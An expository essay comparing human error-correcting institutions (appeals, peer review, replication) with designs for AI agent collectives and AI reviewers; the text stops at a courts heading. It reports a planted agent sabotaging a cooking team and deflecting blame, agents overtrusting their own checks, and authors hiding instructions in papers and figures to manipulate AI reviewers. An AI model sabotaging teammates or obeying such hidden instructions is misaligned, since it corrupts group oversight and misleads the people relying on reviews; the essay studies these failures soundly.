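# Human error-correcting institutions as models for self-correcting groups of AI agents

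## How a group can catch its members' errors

An error-correcting institution is a lasting set of roles and rules through which a group detects, contests and reverses its members' errors. Examples include courts of appeal, scientific journals, company auditors and Wikipedia's volunteer editors. None of them depends on unusually reliable members. If a judge misreads a statute or an editor inserts a false date, the final result can still be correct, provided that someone else can notice the error and someone has the power to reverse it.

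The same problem now comes up with AI. An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and a task and can take a series of actions with little human direction, such as searching files, writing a program, running it and passing on the result. An AI collective is a group of AI agents that read, build on or judge one another's work. In a common arrangement, several agents work in parallel and report to a senior agent, which writes the final answer. Several researchers propose giving such collectives something like courts, audits or peer review, so that one agent's mistake is challenged before others copy it. Whether this can work depends on how much of each institution's success comes from its design and how much from facts about people.

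Many of the agents in an AI collective may be copies of one model, a situation with no close human parallel. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that split into two versions, or start new copies of themselves, give each copy a subtask and then recombine the results. Unlike human reviewers, who have each had a different education, these copies share the same training and differ only in their instructions and the material they are given.

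### Four steps, and a failure at each

Correction takes four steps. Someone has to detect the error, contest it (raise a specific objection that calls for an answer), get a decision from whoever has authority over the work, and repair both the error and any work others have built on it.

Suppose five agents prepare a budget, and one of them enters a price in dollars where the rest of the sheet uses euros. If nobody rereads the entry, the error goes unnoticed. If an agent notices but says only that the total looks high, the others have no specific claim to respond to. If it identifies the exact problem, the coordinating agent may still follow the majority, four to one, and keep the figure. If the coordinator agrees with the objector, the group may correct the sheet but not the three documents that already quote the old total. In all four cases a wrong number remains in use, although in three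 of them an agent noticed the problem.

Experiments have found failures of each kind. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. To test the agents' checks of their own work, the researchers rebuilt the computer's state at the moment each agent first had a complete solution and ran the official grader on it. The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time but caught only 61% of the wrong solutions. Only about half of the solutions that passed an agent's own check were right. Agents fixed the real errors they caught 49% of the time, so they both caught and fixed roughly three in ten wrong solutions.

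*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) suggests that contesting an error is harder than noticing it. The researchers put teams of four AI agents into a cooperative cooking game and secretly instructed one agent in some teams to misbehave about 30% of the time. Teammates named the culprit in at least 88% of cases, but this did not always lead to recovery. When the culprit promised one thing and did another, 61% of cases included a message that both named the agent and described what had gone wrong, and the teams recovered. When the culprit left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, which slowed everyone down without any single obvious offence, only 31% of cases included such a message, and the teams showed no clear recovery. The two kinds of misbehaviour differ in other ways too, so a good diagnosis may be as much a sign of an easier problem as a cause of recovery. Still, a message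 that describes the problem, such as "the right pot only has tomatoes", gives a team much more to act on than one that only names the culprit.

A correct objection can also be outvoted. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), AI agents debated 1,754 questions and split two to one on 686 of them. The outvoted agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. The majority was still more likely to be right on any one question, but always following it meant rejecting every correct dissent.

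### Factual errors and value deviations

A wrong price in a budget is a factual error, and anyone with the invoice can confirm it. A value deviation occurs when an agent departs from the goals or rules that someone has set for it. The group can check the agent's conduct only against those goals or rules, so a dispute about the conduct easily becomes a dispute about the goals or rules themselves.

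In the cooking game, for example, one of the misbehaving agents kept taking over its teammates' stations and doing useful work there. Every move was legal, and the team kept producing soups. The agent was breaking a rule only because the team had divided up the stations at the start. Its teammates at first rearranged their own jobs around it, and when they later complained, it replied, "Wasn't this my job too?" To handle value deviations, an institution therefore needs an agreed standard and someone entitled to interpret it, as well as whatever it needs to catch factual mistakes.

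A group also needs some protection against false accusations. When Heo and colleagues told agents to identify the agent causing each breakdown and confront it directly, the teams with the hardest culprit did better, but teams with no culprit produced 37.5% less.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a checkable record helps. The researchers tested eight models in senior roles. As judges in real US Supreme Court cases, the models read arguments containing one planted false procedural fact, such as the wrong outcome in the lower court, and had the correct record in the file. Only 2.9% of their rulings repeated the falsehood. As chairs deciding on real submissions to a machine-learning conference, the same models had the full paper, three vague reviews and one detailed review that disagreed with them. They followed the vague majority in 48% of decisions,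 with rates ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

That 48% somewhat overstates the failure. The researchers had arranged the vague reviews to oppose the conference's historical decision, which was not necessarily correct, and models that read the paper without reviews often reached a different decision too. The reviews added about 17 percentage points. The quality of an argument is not a value in the sense above, but as with values, no file contains the answer, and on this kind of question the agents relied on the head count.

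### Checks in series and in parallel

A group with two decent checkers must decide how to combine them. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) assumed that everyone who judges projects sometimes accepts bad ones and rejects good ones, and asked how the arrangement of the judges changes the total errors. In what they call a hierarchy, the checks are in series, so a project goes ahead only if both judges approve it. In a polyarchy, the checks are in parallel, so a project needs only one judge's approval, as when an inventor takes an idea to a second firm after the first rejects it.

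Two independent checkers might each approve 20% of bad items and 90% of good ones. If both must approve an item, 4% of bad items (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of good ones (0.9 × 0.9) pass. If one approval is enough, an item fails only when both checkers reject it, so 36% of bad items and 99% of good ones pass.

| Arrangement | Bad items approved | Good items approved |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 90% |
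| Two independent checkers, both must approve | 4% | 81% |
| Two independent checkers, either may approve | 36% | 99% |
| Two checkers with identical errors, either rule | 20% | 90% |

Neither rule is better in general. They give different results only when the checkers disagree, which with these figures happens for 18% of good items and 32% of bad ones. If half the batch is good and a bad item does as much harm as a good one does good, the group should require two approvals, because most disputed items are bad. If 95% of the batch is good, most disputed items are good, and requiring two approvals is better only if a bad item does at least about eleven times as much harm as a good one does good. Deleting a company's database plausibly meets that condition, but correcting spelling does not.

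The checkers may also change their behaviour once they know the arrangement. In the discussion-paper version of the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) let them choose how strict to be, and those in series are laxer than those in parallel because someone else will look at whatever they let through. This can reverse the ranking of the two arrangements. A worse batch of projects favours checks in series when strictness is fixed, but when checkers choose it, parallel checks do better in the worked example whenever good projects make up less than half of the batch. So multiplying error rates, as in the table, is safe only if checkers do not become laxer because others are also checking. More checking also costs money, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, weigh that cost against the gain to find the best size for each kind of organisation.

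The last row of the table matters most for AI collectives. It shows two checkers that make identical errors, as two copies of a model reading the same file might. Under either rule, 20% of bad items and 90% of good ones get through, the same as with one checker, so the second checker adds work without improving the results.

### How many checkers a panel is worth

Most real panels fall somewhere between independence and identity. Their members have correlated errors: they tend to go wrong on the same cases, so that their agreement proves less than it seems to. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number. For n checkers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 if independent, 1 if identical),

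effective number of checkers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of checkers is the number of independent checkers whose average error would have the same variance as the panel's. If the panel's n checkers are independent, the variance of their average error is proportional to 1/n. A correlation of ρ between their errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. As n grows, the effective number therefore approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

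Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to ten AI judges, language models that decide which of two answers is better. Their average error correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the total to five. Ten is also a generous count, because the panel consisted of five small open models with two prompts each.

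Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors were more correlated. Although GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three rival companies and were each right 91–93% of the time, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the three strong judges voting alone were more accurate, getting 93.3% of pairs right, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven.

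That last comparison is a reason to be cautious about the formula. Hossain and colleagues stress that 3.5 describes lost statistical information, that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right, and that three or four judges could not simply replace the ten. An average correlation can also hide a group of judges who share a bias. When the researchers altered the reference answers so that such a group was wrong together, the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its majority verdicts got worse.

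*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an even lower figure from somewhat older models. Nine judges from seven model families, classifying how pairs of sentences relate, were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The case for large panels usually rests on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that the majority of a group of independent voters, each better than chance, becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If the nine judges' errors were independent, their unanimous verdicts would be wrong about 0.02% of the time, but they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Human panels have the same problem, but Kohli estimates that they are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same tasks, assuming that one annotator is interchangeable with another.

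*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of the problem. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice answers to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. In a third test, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

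Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But plausible wrong answers alone don't easily explain the pattern across models. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Waiting for better models therefore won't solve the problem. Shared errors also distort grading. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct, which is one reason AI judges favor similar models.

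A hiring simulation in the same study in effect tests parallel checks. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If twenty firms ranked applicants independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When the twenty firms used a mix of language models, around 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been poor candidates, but the nineteen additional firms still improved applicants' chances far less than independent rankings would have.

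Copies of one model come closest to the last row of the table. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had several copies of a model read the opening of a card game and infer which signalling convention each player was using. Moving from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5 cut the rate of misreadings from 32% to 11%. The chance that three copies all misread the same player fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies had erred independently, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. By a measure based on such joint failures, different from the formula above, three copies of Opus 5.5 are equivalent to 1.11 independent observers. When one copy misread a player, three others did too 78% of the time. Making the model's reasoning thirteen times longer changed almost nothing.

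A copy of a model can still be useful as a checker. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can catch errors in work by the same model by comparing several drafts that disagree, concentrating on one claim, looking up a source that the drafts missed, or following a checklist that people have built from earlier failures. The command-line agents missed errors, but their accuracy still rose by an average of 25 percentage points between first complete solution and final answer, a stage in which they could run tests and see the results. The correlation in the formula therefore depends on what each checker reads and what its task is, as well as on the model. Beaumaster and Schrater report a similar pattern among human forecasters. Those who could see their teammates' forecasts were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters on different teams, while those who had only received the same training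 were not.

### From aligning models to aligning institutions

Most work on making AI systems behave as intended concerns one model at a time. The dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and argue that a two-party relationship cannot scale to billions of agents. They instead propose "institutional alignment", the view that developers should put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents.

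Evans and colleagues take the courtroom as their model, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. In government, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a judicial AI might test whether the executive branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They apply the American founders' principle that no concentration of power should regulate itself to the auditors too, and they expect people to hold some of the roles.

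This short programmatic essay reports no experiment, and its boldest claim is that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role. The evidence on correlated errors counts against that claim when copies of one model fill all the roles. Assigning a role also does not ensure that an agent will perform it. In the simulated conference of Xie and colleagues, one agent recommended a decision on each paper and another, the program chair, could overrule it. When most of the reviews were vague, the program chair followed the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. The researchers then gave the agents explicit lists of duties and told the program chair to override any recommendation based only on a vote count. This reduced the share of decisions that followed the vague majority from 48% to 28%, but the program chair still agreed with the recommendation in 891 of 939 cases.

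## Science: criticism and replication, by people and by AI agents

Human science relies less on assigned duties than the simulated conference of Xie and colleagues did. A chemist in Zurich might check a result from Boston without being told to, because the result matters to their own work or because exposing a rival's error would help their career. AI agents now write and review papers, so science also allows a fairly direct comparison between people and agents in the same jobs.

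### Why scientists look for each other's mistakes

In a 1942 essay later published as *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of four norms that scientists hold one another to. They judge claims regardless of who makes them, share their results, keep personal gain out of their conclusions and practise "organized scepticism", suspending judgment until the evidence is in and exempting no claim from scrutiny. Merton thought fraud was rare because scientists expected other experts to check their work, not because they were unusually honest.

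The philosopher Helen Longino's *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) lists four conditions that such scrutiny requires in practice. A community needs public venues for criticism. It needs uptake, meaning that members change their views in response to criticism. It needs public standards, so that critics can appeal to something other than taste. And it needs "tempered equality of intellectual authority", meaning that expertise counts but power doesn't decide arguments. A community with journals full of criticism can still fail the uptake condition if authors read the objections and carry on as before.

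Norms do not explain why anyone would spend years on an unpopular approach. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher argues that the desire for credit can lead scientists to do so when a pure love of truth would not. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a drug and can choose between two methods. Method A has a 70% chance of success if all ten use it and 65% if seven do. Method B has a 30% chance if three use it. If every laboratory picks the more promising method, the chance of finding the drug is 70%. If three switch to B, the chance that at least one method works rises to 75.5% (1 − 0.35 × 0.70), assuming the two succeed or fail independently.

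A laboratory that only wants to use the likeliest method will stay on method A, but one that wants to make the discovery itself will switch to method B. It has a tenth of a 70% chance on A, or 7%, and would have a third of a 30% chance on B, or 10%. Once three laboratories have moved, each one still on A has a 9.3% chance and little reason to follow, so self-interest leaves the laboratories spread across both methods, which benefits everyone.

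In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens extends the argument to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Society gains a great deal from the first discovery of a drug and almost nothing from the second, so rewarding only the first discoverer keeps rewards in line with benefits.

That custom discourages replication (repeating an earlier study with new evidence), because a replication is by design a second discovery. The replicator earns very little credit if the original result was right, and some if it was wrong, usually after an argument with the people who know the experiment best. Scientists therefore get a lot of credit for proposing a rival theory, a moderate amount for refuting a famous result, and little for checking an ordinary one.

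### One false finding, from submission to retraction

In December 2010 the journal *Science* published a claim by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could build its DNA with arsenic instead of phosphorus, which all other known life requires. Peer review had taken about ten weeks, and the reviewers' reports, which *USA Today* later obtained, were largely favourable.

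Within days of the paper's publication, Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, posted a detailed critique on a personal blog, arguing among other things that the team had not purified the DNA properly. *Science* published eight formal criticisms and a reply from the team about six months after the paper. In July 2012, nineteen months after publication, two groups that had tried to replicate the result reported that the bacterium still needed phosphorus and that they could find no arsenic built into its DNA. *Science* retracted the paper in July 2025, over its authors' objections and without accusing them of misconduct.

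So the correction delay, the time between an error and its effective reversal, was either nineteen months or more than fourteen years, depending on what counts as reversal. Specialists had stopped believing the claim by 2012, but the journal took another thirteen years to retract it. Correction took this long even though the claim was sensational and rivals were eager to test it.

Errors in less famous papers can also come to light quickly, without a replication, if the evidence is open. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) includes an account by Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine of a study they had co-written, which linked women's testosterone levels to their choice of makeup. Soon after publication, a colleague who wanted to use the study's public data and code in a workshop noticed that the statistical model did not allow the effects to vary from one woman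 to another. Jones and DeBruine spent a couple of days checking, found that the main result was no longer statistically significant, and immediately asked the journal to retract the paper.

### How often published findings hold up

The largest recent test of the published record is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) reports the programme's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replicators used the original materials where they could and submitted their plans to peer review in advance. They made the studies large enough that the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting the original effect if it was real and as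 big as first reported.

Just under half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and 55.1% of all claims replicated. For about 40% of papers, the new study found no significant effect, and for about 10% it found a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

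A replication can fail because it differs from the original in some way that matters, so these results don't show that half of the original findings were false. Effect sizes were also likely to shrink somewhat because Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, which are more likely than average to be overestimates. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success, although the highest figure comes from a method that pools the original data with the new data and so partly counts the original study as evidence for itself. Practical constraints may also have skewed the sample, since teams started work on only 198 of 1,500 eligible papers. Even allowing for all this, these papers had passed peer review at well-known journals, and a reader who took that as a guarantee would have been wrong very often.

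The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises two other parts of SCORE that tested whether the original data supported the original conclusions. In the first, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers repeated the same analysis on the same data for 143 papers and got at least roughly the published result for 74% of them. The rate was 91% when the original authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. In the second, at least five independent analysts chose their own reasonable methods for each of 100 papers, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion.

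### Self-correction has to be attempted

Years before these results, Ioannidis (2012) argued in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* that nothing about science guarantees that it will correct its errors. He started from the possible combinations of a discovery and an attempt to replicate it.

| | Replication gets it right | Replication gets it wrong | Nobody replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
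| The finding is true | Optimal | False nonreplication | Unconfirmed discovery |
| The finding is false | Self-correcting | Perpetuated fallacy | Unchallenged fallacy |

Only one of the six combinations is self-correction, and it requires a competent attempt at replication. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012) searched a century of articles in psychology's hundred leading journals and estimated that only about 1% were replications. Ioannidis concluded that in several fields, including many areas of psychology, unchallenged fallacies and fallacies confirmed by bad replications might make up most of the evidence in circulation. SCORE's figures are compatible with a share not far short of a majority, but they can't settle the question, because a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

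Authors are often best placed to notice errors in their own studies because they saw how the work was done, but they may not disclose them. In an anonymous survey of 316 scientists for the Loss-of-Confidence Project, run by Rohrer and colleagues, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. Only 17% of those cases were on the public record in any form. Scientists who had kept quiet could give more than one reason: 68% did not feel sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 24% feared how others would see their loss of confidence.

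The researchers recruited volunteers, largely through social media and mailing lists, so 44% is not an estimate for scientists in general. This sampling less easily explains the gap between private doubt and public correction. The project invited psychologists to state such doubts publicly under their own names and received thirteen statements, although about 12% of survey respondents described a case that would have qualified.

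SCORE's results are discouraging, but the programme is evidence that science can correct itself. Its 865 researchers tested the work of their own disciplines, published the unflattering answer in *Nature* and released the data. The programme also found that scientists were fairly good at telling which findings to trust. According to the Center for Open Science, two methods of collecting human forecasts predicted replication outcomes correctly 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures. Specialists' private beliefs may therefore be more accurate than the findings in their journals.

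The reply is right about what scientists can do, but weaker as a claim about what they ordinarily do. SCORE needed funding from a military agency, covered 164 of the 3,900 papers from which it drew claims, and reported its results eight to seventeen years after the papers were published. The good forecasts also point to a failure, because if experts can spot a doubtful finding, the community has detected the problem but not recorded it. A specialist may hear such doubts at conferences, but an outsider who reads the journals will not, and an AI agent that searches the literature for facts to build on is mostly in the outsider's position.

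### AI systems as authors and reviewers

In October 2025 a group based mainly at Stanford held Agents4Science, an online conference where AI systems were the papers' first authors and also their reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 315 submissions and turned away 62 as incomplete. Three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each of the other 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48.

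The three models applied very different standards despite having the same instructions. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.2. On the papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5 and Claude differed from the expert by about one point on average, and Gemini by 2.73. Scoring every paper 3.5 without reading it would have been more accurate than Gemini, since that score could never be off by more than 2.5. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only the experiments that worked. The models also caught real faults, such as an abstract that contradicted the results and a statistic that differed between the text and a table.

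The human experts saw only papers that the AI reviewers had already rated highly, so the conference's results can show that the AI reviewers let some weak papers through, but not how many good ones they rejected. The organisers' other checks may have been more useful than the scores. A program that searched the web for every cited work flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 56% of the submissions. Another found two papers containing instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers.

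*Science*'s reviewers missed the arsenic error in 2010, so it is fairer to compare automated reviewers with how people actually review. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* for the automated reviewer in their AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The reviewer produces five reviews and combines them into a decision. On papers from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, it matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and weak papers, but it made nearly the opposite mistakes.

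| Reviewer | Weak papers accepted | Good papers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 48% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers | 52% | 83% | 66% |

Reviewers with equal accuracy on this measure can perform very differently in practice. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers were good, then at these rates the human reviewers would accept 48 good papers and 153 weak ones, while the automated reviewer would accept 83 good papers and 468 weak ones. The more weak submissions a conference receives, the less suitable a lenient reviewer is.

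"Good" in this table only means that a human committee accepted the paper, and committees are unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun. The two rows also describe different conferences in different years. The table does establish a tendency to accept papers, and the inflated scores at Agents4Science are further evidence of it.

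### Better reviews, and what they leave open

The newest models write much better reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 expert reviews of 124 draft papers, mostly from the social sciences. The expert reviews came from a Harvard service that pays selected experts to comment on drafts, and 88% of the authors who responded to a survey rated the expert reviews they received as high or very high quality. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI review won in 132 of 134 pairs, and in the other two GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order.

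An AI judge might favor AI prose, so King and Worthington took several precautions, including asking people. Three former journal editors, who did not know which review was which, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). They had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how useful a review looked but not whether it was right. A separate audit checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and marked 5.5% of the AI's claims as wrong (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% of the experts' (152 of 956). The audit is the strongest evidence for the AI reviews because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste in reviews.

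Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington themselves cite a study of 119 papers at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The peer-review newsletter Scalene describes another study in which AI reviewers compared well with the best reviewers at *Nature* but made more factual errors than people did. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) finds that AI reviews cover more of the concerns human reviewers raise than a single human review does, but that most of this advantage disappears after adjusting for length. Differences between models may explain some of the conflict, and the field is changing too quickly for any one of these results to be final.

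None of these studies measured whether a review stops a false finding. The Harvard service helps authors improve drafts and makes no decisions about publication. Turner (2026) argues in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that helping an author is a different job from deciding what to publish, which still needs an accountable editor. Whether people or machines do it, auditing reviews against the manuscript can't reveal that the manuscript's data are wrong, and most of the SCORE papers had no obvious flaws in the text. SCORE tested three automated systems at predicting which findings would replicate, and the Center for Open Science reports that none was consistently effective. The programme began in 2019, so that result is weak evidence about the latest language models. Testing them on the same 274 claims, with precautions against models that have already seen the replication results,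 would be more informative than another comparison of reviews.

AI-written reviews are already appearing at conferences, before any such test has been done. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that a detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared AI and human reviews from that conference and found that AI reviewers agree with each other too much, both about a single paper and across papers. This is the problem of correlated errors, so a third AI review may add little to the first two. Authors also have a strong incentive to find out what a widely used AI reviewer rates highly. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of a newsletter on AI in science, points to cases in which researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers inside published figures.

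### Criticism without uptake

Even good criticism helps only if it changes the work, and the best evidence on whether this happens with AI agents is discouraging. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One of them said the agent had committed a "proof by example" fallacy by trying a few unsuccessful signals and concluding that no signal could work.

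The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. Over about fifteen rounds, the separate reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its final reports contained many of the points that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper accurately reported how little they had found, but they did not redesign the experiments. When one outside tool reviewed the paper more favorably than the rest, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

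Kirgis and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the agents' failure to prioritize. The reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. A human author with a stake in the question would probably have seen that a hand-picked dataset mattered more than a missing reference. In Longino's terms, the agents had venues for criticism and a public standard but lacked uptake of criticism.

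Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own preferred way of answering the question, knew that an AI had written the papers. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since. Results were more mixed in a much larger exercise that Torres summarises, in which 936 agents at 35 laboratories produced 936 studies over twelve weeks. Raters who did not know the source scored these studies higher than recent human preprints on rigour and restraint in their claims, but lower on novelty and significance.

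In mathematics, agents can get stricter feedback. A proof checker such as Lean rejects any invalid step, even if the author adds a caveat. People then have to check only whether the formal statement matches the advertised theorem. The two can differ, and Torres notes such a gap in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication.

### More papers than anyone can review

The time it took to write a paper used to limit how many needed review. Torres observes that AI-generated research is now accumulating faster than researchers can check and understand it. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the main server for unreviewed papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, limited each submitter to two papers a month.

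arXiv's moderators do not even carry out full peer review. They only check that a paper is on topic and looks like research. If even that light check needs a cap, journals that need two or three careful readers per paper are in a worse position. A cap per person is also a crude remedy, since it treats a careful author with three good papers like a careless one with three bad ones, and it relies on every submitter having one identity.

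AI has also made criticism easier to produce. *Letter Mills* (Maier, 2026) describes how someone can use AI to turn an unstated detail in a published paper into a formal objection backed by elaborate mathematics. The objection may miss the point even if its equations are correct. The original authors have to work out whether it does, while the critic may gain a publication in a prominent journal. In Longino's account, a community should respond to criticism, but this is a reasonable demand only while objections take some effort to produce.

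### A journal for AI agents

Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that these problems are a reason to redesign scientific publishing for agents instead of giving them the human version. The November paper sets out seven principles and draws on Merton, Longino and Kitcher, and on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as pastures and fisheries.

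| Principle | What it would mean for a journal |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision | Agents must review in order to publish |
| Accountable and contestable authority | Editors keep their powers by performing well, and authors can appeal |
| Functional differentiation | Reviewers judge soundness separately from importance |
| Pluralism and independence | Reviewers come from different operators and model families |
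| Criticism and correction | Replications earn rewards, and the record stays open to revision |
| Human direction | People set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | Researchers test rival rules and revise them |

The first rule is meant to correct the imbalance behind arXiv's cap. An agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it) earns credits for adequate reviews and spends them on submissions. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator has to supply three reviews for every paper it submits, so the supply of reviews grows with the number of submissions, whereas human journals rely on reviewers' goodwill.

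However, a review takes a human hours, while an agent can produce one for a few cents' worth of computing. An operator could therefore earn unlimited credits with plausible but empty reviews unless someone can tell them from real ones. Törnberg recognises this danger, along with the risk that operators will trade favourable reviews, and suggests that the reviews be reviewed too. But if the editors who judge them are also agents, the scheme depends on the kind of judgment that was least reliable at Agents4Science. It might work better for the journal to slip in manuscripts with known mistakes and give credits only to the reviewers who find them.

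Reviewers are less likely to share errors if they come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and if each records an assessment before seeing the others'. Leading models from rival companies still make highly correlated errors, so these measures will probably help only in part. Requiring different operators also protects tempered equality of authority, which an operator could otherwise defeat by making a thousand copies of an agent and having each count as a reviewer. Törnberg therefore holds the operator responsible, since its identity persists when agents come and go.

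Authors would also have the right to appeal a decision to an outside body that did not make it and has the power to reverse it. Törnberg warns that appeals will repeat the original bias unless the appeal body is truly independent. For agents, that body would presumably need a different model as well as a different operator, or the appeal would in effect go back to the original reviewer.

The revisable record may be the most useful of the proposals, and it requires no new abilities from agents. It would record a claim's current standing separately from the fact that a journal published it, and would link each correction to later work that relies on the claim. The arsenic paper's status could then have changed in July 2012, without a thirteen-year argument over whether it deserved retraction. Rohrer and colleagues describe a smaller case in which a German weekly repeated a psychology finding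 in 2018, after a correction had been printed, because nothing had alerted the journalist to the correction. The journalist then corrected the article within a month. An agent could check a claim's status every time it looked the claim up, which few human readers would do.

Törnberg has built a working version, MoltJournal, which implements five of the seven principles. According to Torres, software enforces the rules and there is no editor-in-chief. Agents earn the right to publish only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate, and every submission, review and decision goes into a log that anyone can download.

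MoltJournal has not yet produced evidence that its rules work. Törnberg presents the journal as an illustration and proposes experiments, but reports no results. The central idea is to give the same models the same tasks under different rules, such as compulsory reviewing in one group and voluntary reviewing in another, and count how many known errors each group finds. This is a good idea, and nobody can run that comparison on human science, where the people and budgets differ along with the rules. Törnberg both designed and operates MoltJournal, so a test by someone else would be more convincing. Outsiders could start with the public log.

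## Courts: opposing advocates, appeal, and debate between AI models

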